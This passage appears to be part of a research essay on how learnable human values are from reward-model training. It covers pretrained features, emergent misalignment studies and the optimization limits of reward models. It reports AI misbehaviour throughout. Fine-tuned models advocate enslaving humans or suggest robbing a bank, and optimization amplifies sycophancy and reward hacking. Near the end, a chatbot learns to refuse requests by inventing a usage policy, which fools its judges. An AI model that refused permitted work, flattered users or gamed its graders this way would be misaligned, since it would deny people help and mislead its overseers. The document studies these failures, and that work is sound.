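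Researchers could start with invented policies, whose true conditions they know. They could write some exceptions that require all of several facts and others that depend on the parity of several facts, and include the same number of cases of each exception in the training data to remove the effect of rarity. As the number of facts increases, the curves for the first kind should stay fairly close together, while the curves for parities should spread far apart.

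The test cases would need to include near misses, which look exceptional but keep their ordinary verdict. Without them, a model could get a perfect score by reversing its verdict whenever a case looked unusual. The researchers should also keep the number of passes through the data fixed. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) found that small language models trained on rules with exceptions became more accurate when they saw the same examples more times.

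A flat learning curve could still rise suddenly later, as it did in the experiments on sparse parities. The experiment should therefore start with two or three facts, where improvement comes soon enough to observe, and measure how much longer learning takes with each added fact. Finally, the researchers would state the condition to the model. If the model then applied it correctly after failing to learn it from verdicts, poor reading could not explain the earlier failure.

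Researchers could then apply the same method to real human judgments. They would start from cases in which people are consistent and agree, but a trained model gets the verdict wrong. They would collect thousands of verdicts on variations of those cases and compare the resulting curve with the curves from the invented policies. The interacting facts may be difficult to count because people can't always say what their verdict depends on. When they can't, nobody could state the condition to the model either. The count also depends on which features the model has already learned in pretraining.

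## Whether pretraining already supplies the features that values depend on

A rule that is very hard to learn from raw inputs can be easy for a network that already computes the right feature. Suppose the verdict is again the product of harm, consent and competence, each written as +1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally common. A reward model scores acts with a weighted sum of features, starts with every weight at zero, and trains on the squared error. At the start, the slope of the average error with respect to each weight is −2 times the correlation between that weight's feature and the verdict.

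| Feature | Correlation with the verdict | Slope for its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, consent or competence alone | 0 | 0 |
| Product of any two | 0 | 0 |
| Product of all three | 1 | −2 |

If the network supplies only the three facts and their pairwise products, no weight ever moves. If it also supplies the product of all three, the weight on that product can go from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the error drops to zero. A feature for the product of harm and consent would also help if the learner can multiply features, because it would then have to find a combination of two features instead of three.

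The same holds for a parity of ten facts. Suppose one of a network's million internal features is that parity, and the others are unrelated to it. About 40 labelled cases would almost certainly be enough to identify the right feature. The parity is no simpler than before, but the search for it already happened in whatever training produced the feature.

For a language model, that earlier training is mostly pretraining on predicting the next word in large amounts of text. A goal that an untrained network could never learn might therefore have high gradient alignment when training starts from pretrained weights. Whether human values are such a goal depends on whether a model trained on human text already has the features that moral verdicts depend on.

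### From bad code to bad advice

Some of the best evidence that pretraining already supplies the features that values depend on came from an accidental finding. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

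In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so safety training cannot explain the link between bad car advice and bank robbery.

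A set of wrong answers about cars doesn't explain what is wrong with robbing a bank. If the model had to build its idea of bad conduct from those answers, it could have learned only about cars, so it must already have represented wrong answers about cars and bank robbery as related. Wang and colleagues got the same result with reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each answer instead of a text to imitate. They infer that general misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because training draws on a representation the model already has.

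It also took only about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The same amount of training on correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. So few examples could hardly teach a model the difference between good and bad conduct, but they could teach a model that already represents this difference to favor good conduct.

### Directions for bad conduct

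To find that distinction inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used on preference data. It produced 2.1 million features, each a direction in the model's internal activity. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm.

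Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction without an autoencoder. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a similar calculation. For each of 50 prompts, it takes the model's average internal activity over a misaligned answer and subtracts the average over an aligned answer to the same prompt. The direction is the mean of these differences:

v = (1/50) × sum over prompts of (average activity, misaligned − average activity, aligned).

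Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different kinds of bad advice yield nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that a direction calculated this way may also pick up differences in style or content between the two sets of answers.

The agreement depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from a wider range of datasets.

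| Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same content rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

Removing a direction found in a different model can increase misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. So different kinds of bad training probably don't all cause misalignment through the same direction.

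Li and colleagues' other main result supports the idea that pretrained features matter. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful on more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also report that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. The features a model starts with seem to determine how far training on one kind of conduct affects other kinds, even if no single feature covers all conduct.

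### Reward models with a few inputs

If a model already holds the features that people's preferences depend on, a reward model should need to learn little more than how to weight them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *SparseRM*. They left a language model, Gemma-2-9B-it, unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder to find the 128 features most typical of preferred answers and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. For each answer, they measured the model's internal state along the directions of these 256 features. They then trained a small network to turn these measurements into a score, using only about 1,000 pairs of answers per dataset.

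| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, so we can't conclude much about those particular features from the high accuracy. It is still good evidence that the information was present and easy to extract, because nothing inside the language model changed. However, the scoring network had a hidden layer of 512 neurons, so it could have combined directions nonlinearly instead of just adding them up.

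*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that computes reward as a weighted sum of features. The largest version cuts a Llama model in half and passes the internal state at the cut through a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Each feature has one weight. For example, a feature for harmful advice received a negative weight. This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random weights lowered the score to 68.4.

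The comparison suggests that features learned from general text help with preferences. But Zhang and colleagues kept only the autoencoder fixed and trained the layers below it on 80,000 preference pairs. Those layers could have learned to encode new information in the existing features, so the result does not show that pretraining supplied everything the weighted sum used.

### Moral content, or the word "morally"

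A feature's label can also mislead. GPT-4o labeled one feature in that reward model "ethical considerations" after reading texts that activated it. One of those texts is an offer to answer further questions, which has little to do with ethics.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this kind of label in 14 open-weight models with one to 14 billion parameters. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that affects the answer might respond to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or only to the word "morally". To separate these possibilities, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involved prudence, etiquette, taste or the use of evidence, and a third group described good and bad events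 that were nobody's doing, such as harvests. Each phrase appeared both with and without "morally". Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

The researchers first looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied one head's output from the model's run on the better version of a phrase into its run on the worse version, and recorded how much the model's verdict changed. Comparing the raw changes can make far too many heads look specific to morality. In one small model, 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, mainly because every head's effects were larger on the moral prompts. Liga and colleagues therefore measured each head's share of the total effect on a pair. They selected ten heads per model on an older set of moral pairs and tested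 them on the new ones.

Those ten heads mattered about as much for other norms as for morality. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. In 400 short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing the ten heads eliminated 37–39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1–3%. When the models had to choose between two labelled options instead of completing a sentence with a word like "good", only about half of them clearly relied on these heads.

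The features from sparse autoencoders did worse. Those that had seemed to detect moral content were 70–99% as active on phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral phrases. Without the word "morally", their activity on moral phrases fell to 1–33% of its former level, so they were mostly detecting the word. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models may have moral features that this method missed.

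Other tests show that the models distinguish moral matters from the rest. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they matched the annotators' choice of standard 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity picked out the moral case 90% of the time in a set of pairs that differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. But removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested.

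These results are mostly good news for a learner. All 14 models have a direction that raises or lowers verdicts of every kind, whether about cruelty, bad manners or a poor harvest. A reward model can use this direction even if it is not specifically moral. But almost everybody judges the phrases in the study the same way, so while the results show that models represent ordinary goodness and badness, they don't show whether models represent the conditions that decide difficult cases.

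### One direction for goodness, one for elephants

A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* takes emergent misalignment as evidence that human values are simple. The commenter reasons that if one or a few directions control everything from bad code to support for Hitler, a model's whole understanding of morality must fit into a very small space. The reply is that a single direction for morality, like one for elephants, would still rely on a concept that the model stores elsewhere.

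In a model with eight billion parameters, a direction is a list of about 4,000 numbers, which takes up around eight kilobytes. The list means nothing without the layers that produce the activity it refers to. The full set of parameters takes up around eight gigabytes, a million times as much. The first commenter accepted the correction and suggested that the model's idea of goodness consists of the many weights that the direction interacts with. On that view, the size of the model sets only an upper limit on how complicated the idea is, because the same weights also store everything else the model has learned.

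The reply is therefore right about description length. It is also right that counting directions does not predict how many examples a mind needs to learn about goodness or elephants, if the mind starts with neither concept. But a pretrained model that already has the elephant direction needs only a handful of labelled sentences to learn to flag elephants, because it only has to learn which direction to use. A more complicated concept does not make this step harder. Liu and colleagues' 1,000 pairs per dataset were enough for much the same reason.

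The first commenter also guesses that if we could collect people's ratings of how good every possible action is, ten or fewer underlying factors might explain 95% of the variation, with general goodness as the largest. That may be so, but a hidden parity that decided 2% of cases would fit within the remaining 5%, since it would account for only about 4% of the variation.

### When the exceptions have no feature

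Suppose pretraining has supplied a direction for ordinary goodness but no feature for some condition that reverses the verdict in unusual cases. A reward model would learn the ordinary part from very few judgments, but it would still have to search for that condition, now among combinations of the model's internal features instead of combinations of listed facts. This search could take much longer, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three facts out of 100 but about 46 trillion ways to choose three features out of 65,000.

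On the other hand, such features are almost always off, which helps the learner. In Zhang and colleagues' reward model, an average feature is active on at most 0.3% of inputs. If ten independent features, each active that often, reversed the verdict whenever an odd number of them were on, then when one was on, the other nine would all be off 97% of the time. Each feature would therefore almost always reverse the verdict when it appeared, so a learner could treat the parity as ten separate exceptions and learn them one at a time. It would still have little evidence about cases where several features occur together.

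A condition must meet more requirements to be hard to learn for a pretrained model than for an untrained one. No existing feature can already track it, and the features it combines must often be active together. To check whether a feature is missing, a researcher could freeze a model and train a weighted sum of its internal features only on exceptional cases, including near misses. If the sum does better than chance on new cases, pretraining has supplied at least part of the condition. *SparseRM* reports accuracies of 90–95%, but its datasets do not separate exceptions from ordinary cases, so these results cannot show whether the feature is missing.

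### How pretraining could find hard features

Pretraining also uses gradient descent, so it faces the same obstacle as any other training. If a condition is a parity of ten facts out of 100, the useful difference in the gradients is about 10⁻⁹, and detecting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ examples, which is 100,000 times the number of words in a ten-trillion-word text collection. A parity of four facts takes about a million examples, which such a collection might well contain. A large amount of text therefore helps with conditions that depend on a few facts, but not with those that depend on many.

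Features for ordinary good and bad conduct were probably easy to learn in pretraining, because they help to predict so many words. Knowing that a character is a villain makes much of what the character says and does more predictable, so a network gets a strong training signal to track villainy. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most activated the influential features, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

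That search identifies texts that activate the features, which may not be the texts that created them. The models' pretraining data are secret, so the researchers had to use a substitute. Fine-tuning models on the human-written documents they found did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The features may also be hard to keep out of a model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different pretraining data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one trained on filtered data.

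A condition that matters only in rare cases predicts far fewer words, so the signal for it is much weaker. But text also contains the intermediate steps that lead to a verdict. A court's judgment may report that a patient agreed to an operation, then that she was sedated at the time, and then that her consent was invalid. In pretraining, a network learns to predict each of these words, so it can learn how sedation affects consent separately from how consent affects the verdict. It can also learn the first link from medical texts that contain no verdict. Human writing contains many such intermediate results, which can make even a large parity learnable. People also state many rules outright in writing.

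Pretraining is therefore least likely to have found a condition that depends on many facts at once, that people apply consistently, and that nobody has even partly put into words.

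## What each answer implies for reward models

To train a chatbot on human judgments, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer. A reward model is trained on many such choices to score any answer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers with high scores. The statistical query dimension of human goals affects how accurate the scores can become, but it doesn't determine what happens once a chatbot is trained to maximise them.

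### From comparisons to a score

The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

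As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, if the score is a weighted sum of features, training a reward model on pairs of answers amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. In practice, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network.

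The limits on learning from averages apply here too. If all the weights start at zero and people's choices don't correlate with any of these differences, the weights stay at zero.

In the second stage, developers raise the chatbot's average score while penalising it for departing too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the chatbot may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

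old probability × e^(β × score).

The number β measures how hard the training optimizes. Real training only approximates this solution. Developers can also leave the chatbot unchanged, draw several answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one.

### When training can find the goal

Even if the optimistic view is right and gradient descent can learn human goals accurately, including their exceptions, the reward model will still make errors because human choices are noisy, biased and incomplete. More data averages out the noise, but better coverage requires pairs of answers that differ in new ways.

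Bias is harder to deal with, because a reward model trained on a larger number of biased choices learns the bias more precisely. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer over a correction 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. The Bradley–Terry model then gives agreement a lead of only 0.2 points. If a fifth of the original chatbot's answers wrongly agree with the user, optimizing with β = 5 raises that share to about 40%, and β = 10 raises it to 65%. In their experiments, such gaps were common and changed the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising, but a developer can apply it only to a fault that someone has noticed.

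Optimizing an accurate score can even produce worse results than not optimizing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a score that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, and doing worse on that goal than ordinary behaviour does. In its traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a system that controls some of the cars and optimizes average speed does worse on the true goal than typical human drivers.

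### The fragility of value

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that optimizing the world for a slightly wrong description of human values could produce a result that is worthless by the correct one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves a version of this for a world with finitely many states. People give each state a value between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best), and the values are not all equal. Training guarantees that the AI system's values match people's on all but a fixed share of the states.

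If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass this test once the test allows disagreement on a single state. A set of values is catastrophic if a system that optimizes for it harder and harder ends up in the state people value least. The proof uses a set identical to human values except that the worst state has a value of 1. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction, where an AI system controls two switches.

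| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The human values in this example are very easy to learn, so the danger doesn't come from high statistical query dimension. Twenty switches would have about a million settings, and the test would have to rule out errors in all of them.

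People are safer when they consider more states perfect. If they consider some states perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic system has to misjudge every perfect state and at least one other. But in a continuous world, where small changes to a state change its value only slightly, catastrophic values exist however strict the test is. The system may value states almost exactly as people do, except for a narrow spike in value at the worst state.

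Cross and colleagues also consider a system whose goals include everything people care about, but which trades them off differently than people do. In their example, people train a restaurant's AI system both to serve many meals and to satisfy customers. Under some trade-offs, the system serves as many meals as possible and gives up customer satisfaction entirely.

These theorems prove that catastrophic values can pass the test, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that under a strict test the most natural candidates would match human values well. How likely training is to produce catastrophic values depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Suppose there are a million states, the best of which is worth 0.9 to people, and the system assigns random values between 0 and 1 to 1,000 of them. Almost certainly, at least one of those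 values exceeds 0.9, so the optimizer ends up in a misjudged state. That state is typically no better than one picked at random, though it is unlikely to be the worst. Trained networks tend to give similar cases similar scores, so they don't make isolated random errors like these. Their errors can instead cover whole regions of similar cases, as with sycophancy.

Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how hard a system optimizes. One proposal is a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best. If one available action in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% can be, even if the disastrous actions all score highest. However, a quantilizer also gives up some of the benefit of the best actions.

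### When the whole goal is hard to find

If human preferences were a large hidden parity, a reward model would stay at 50% accuracy on new comparisons. For a parity of ten balanced facts out of 100, ten million comparisons would help hardly more than one million. The model might still memorise its training data, so developers would have to test it on held-out comparisons. A thousand would be enough, since a model that guesses scores between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

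Developers would therefore notice this failure before doing much harm. They would have no reason to optimize against such a model, and if they did, the chatbot would drift towards whatever behaviour the noise in the training data favoured. Developers do not face this situation, because real reward models do clearly better than chance.

### When only the exceptions are hard to find

A mixed goal is more dangerous because the reward model would probably look good to its developers. If a hidden parity decides 10% of cases, the model can guess on those and still be right 95% of the time, provided it gets the other 90% right.

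Optimization then improves what the score measures and may leave the rest to chance. Suppose a good answer must meet ten conditions that the reward model cannot detect, and an ordinary answer meets each one independently half the time. If selecting for a high score does not affect these conditions, about one answer in 1,000 meets all ten. Someone who could recognise such an answer might find one by reading 1,000 candidates, but the reward model could not pick it out.

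That calculation assumes the conditions are independent of the score, which is a stronger assumption than zero correlation. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization changes the share of answers with any given property by exactly

covariance of the property with e^(β × score) / average of e^(β × score).

When β is small, this is close to β times the covariance of the property with the score itself. A zero correlation therefore removes only the effect of weak optimization. Under strong optimization, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the result and even reverse its direction.

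A hidden parity shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer is acceptable when an even number of ten facts hold, and that in the original chatbot's answers each fact holds half the time, independently of the others. The score is a weighted sum of the ten facts, with weights of equal size, perhaps because each fact also matters in ordinary cases. The score is uncorrelated with the parity in those answers, but optimization pushes every fact towards the state the score favours, and once nearly all of them are in those states, the parity is no longer random.

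| β × size of each weight | How often each fact is in its favoured state | Acceptable answers, if the score favours an even number of the facts | Acceptable answers, if it favours an odd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 88% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 97.6% | 2.4% |

Whether optimization helps or hurts depends on how many of the ten facts the score happens to favour, and that number is unrelated to what people want. If even one of the ten has no effect on the score, the share of acceptable answers stays at 50% however hard the chatbot optimizes. A developer who tests only mild optimization would see no problem in any of these cases.

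Optimization can also make exceptional cases more common. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows that when optimization favours high-scoring cases, the share of problematic cases rises if their scores are above average. If the share of hard cases grew from 10% to 60%, a reward model that guesses in those cases and is right in all others would fall from 95% accuracy to 70%, even if the model stayed the same.

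### Rare cases and hard cases

A reward model can also fail on exceptions simply because it has seen too few of them. Gaikwad's main result shows how much data rarity alone requires. A fraction α of cases is affected, and there are two possible reward functions that differ only in those cases. People's choices there lean slightly one way or the other, with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, and the learner has to work out which. If something flags the affected cases, the learner can reduce the expected loss from γ, the cost of choosing the wrong reward function, to η by drawing at most

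log(γ/η) / (2αε²)

cases on average. With 1% of cases affected and ε = 0.1, so that choices split 60 to 40, a hundredfold reduction takes about 23,000 cases. Only about 230 of them are affected, and people need to judge only those. Gaikwad also proves a lower bound, which implies that no method can guarantee this reduction with fewer than about 4,000 queries. These costs are substantial but manageable, and they only double when the affected cases become half as common.

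The learner in this problem has only two candidates to choose between. If the affected cases instead depended on a parity of ten facts out of 100, there would be 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. With the same 60–40 split and balanced facts, a learner that could check every candidate would almost certainly identify the right parity from about 3,500 comparisons on flagged cases. Getting that many would require drawing about 350,000 cases, only 15 times as many as before. Gradient descent would still need vastly more data. Developers can therefore handle a rare exception by collecting more data, but a hard one requires a different method, such as a direct search through combinations of facts from an existing list.

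### Barriers that remain with unlimited computing power

Two other theoretical limits sound similar but concern how much people have to communicate. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which N agents, both humans and AI systems, must come to approximately agree about M objectives. In the worst case, they have to exchange a number of bits proportional to at least

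M × N² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the disagreement they can tolerate. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, so no improvement in training could remove it.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) assumes that people can convey only a limited amount of information about their values. Suppose there are about a million equally likely goals, each requiring a different action, and people's feedback can carry at most nine bits in total. By Cao's formula, any learner then picks the wrong action at least half the time, however many labels it receives. This bound depends on the nine-bit limit being fixed. If questions about new cases draw out new information, the error can fall below half.

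Neither limit makes a hidden parity much harder to learn. A person who knows which ten of 100 facts matter can convey them in 44 bits, yet a network may never find them from verdicts. Conversely, a thousand unrelated values might take a long time to communicate even if gradient descent could easily learn each one. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly, because finite samples will miss some rare and harmful situations. That advice still applies to mixed goals.

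### Testing the exceptions separately

The simplest remedy is to measure accuracy on the exceptional cases alone. A reward model that guesses in those cases will score about 50% on them, which makes its failure on a mixed goal as visible as failure on a goal that is hard throughout. About 400 comparisons are enough to distinguish 50% from 60%. If exceptions make up 10% of the data, a random sample of 4,000 comparisons would contain about that many.

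Existing tests already divide their cases into groups, mostly by subject. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether reward models can pick the best of four answers, and weights its six domains equally in the overall score. A model that scored 90% in five domains and guessed in the sixth would still average a respectable 79%. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which emphasise where a reward model does badly, predict the performance of the model trained against it more accurately than average scores do.

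RM-Bench, which *RightDiff* (2026) describes, comes closer to testing exceptions. It pairs a good answer containing a deliberate error with a weaker answer in a more polished style, so a reward model that relies on style picks the wrong one. Designing this test required someone to suspect that reward models rely on style, and nobody can design a test for a condition they haven't thought of.

Developers could look for such conditions among the cases that a reward model gets wrong. They would have to measure its accuracy on new variations of those cases, because the originals were chosen for being wrong and its accuracy on them would be zero. They would also still need a way to fix the problem after testing had located it.

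### Explanations and stated rules

Explanations can make a hard condition learnable by revealing intermediate steps, even if they skip some. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models learn parities from worked solutions that give the running result after each bit. When the solutions skip every other result, the model has to discover two new bits at a time. Finding two bits at once among 100 takes only about 100 training steps under the formula that Abbe and colleagues conjectured, so incomplete explanations could still help enormously.

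*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a training method that starts by showing the model most of a worked solution, then gradually withdraws it. On a parity task with limited examples, this method succeeded where ordinary fine-tuning followed by rewards for correct answers failed.

People's explanations of their moral judgments are less reliable than worked solutions to a parity problem. Someone may sincerely give a reason that did not affect their verdict, or leave out the one that did. The evidence from language models is mixed, since GPT-4o learned more about exceptions from explanations but Gemini learned more from verdicts alone.

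*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations that some reward models write before choosing between answers. It first checked whether existing models reach the right verdict for the reasons that human experts give. In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 checked the lengths and found that one answer left out the product's name. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer as o3, but its stated reasons were the answer's emojis and a heading that promised advertisements under 100 characters. Across the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less often. The best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

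Wang and colleagues then trained reward models using the product of two scores as the reward, one for reaching the correct verdict and one for how well the model's reasons matched human reasons. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this improved accuracy by 3% on RM-Bench and 7% on JudgeBench, another test of difficult comparisons. The share of human reasons that the model recovered rose from 25% to 37%. Explanations therefore contain information that reward models do not get from verdicts, but the improvement could come from better checking of ordinary requirements, so it isn't evidence that the verdicts depended on hard conditions.

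When people can put a condition into words, developers can give the rule to the reward model, so training doesn't have to search for it. But *SafePyramid* found that models often misapply written exceptions. Rules also leave out the unstated part of human values.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out intermediate steps can apply a long condition one fact at a time, so reasoning helps with conditions that are hard to compute in one step. The judge still has to learn which facts matter. If developers reward it only for correct final verdicts, it has to find the right steps by trial and error.

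Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, show when this works. For each possible step, they divide the chance of a correct verdict when the model takes that step by the chance when it doesn't. Training reinforces the step if this ratio is above 1. Suppose a judge model has to pick ten facts out of 100 in a fixed order, and any wrong pick makes its verdict a coin flip. If it picks at random, choosing the right first fact helps only when the other nine picks are also right, so the ratio is 1 + 10⁻¹⁸. If pretraining has already taught it to get each of the other picks right 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.39, and it can learn the missing step quickly. Rewards for correct verdicts can therefore teach a model the missing steps when its reasoning is already mostly right, but they can't teach it the reasoning from scratch.

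Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning by training chatbots against them. A large language model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for human judgment. It supplied the scores for training the smaller judges and later evaluated the chatbots trained against them. Judges without reasoning led to reward hacking. As training went on, the chatbots' scores from these judges kept rising, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Giving these judges written criteria from gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem.

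The large model gave very high scores to chatbots trained with reasoning judges, but only if the judges had learned from the large model's reasoning as well as its scores. We would expect this if the steps were hard to find from scores alone. However, the written reasoning also gave the judges far more text to learn from, which alone might explain the difference.

The high scores were also misleading. One chatbot, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a usage policy, invent a matching policy, and then declare its refusal appropriate. The large model gave these responses high scores, even though its instructions included a rule against such manipulation. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where the chatbot beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

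The two kinds of judge had looked much more alike before any chatbot was trained. After fine-tuning, the judges agreed with the large model almost equally often on a fixed test set, but Liu and colleagues found that this agreement did not reflect how well they worked in training. To find out whether a judge is safe to optimize against, developers therefore have to train a chatbot against it and have people read the highest-scoring answers.
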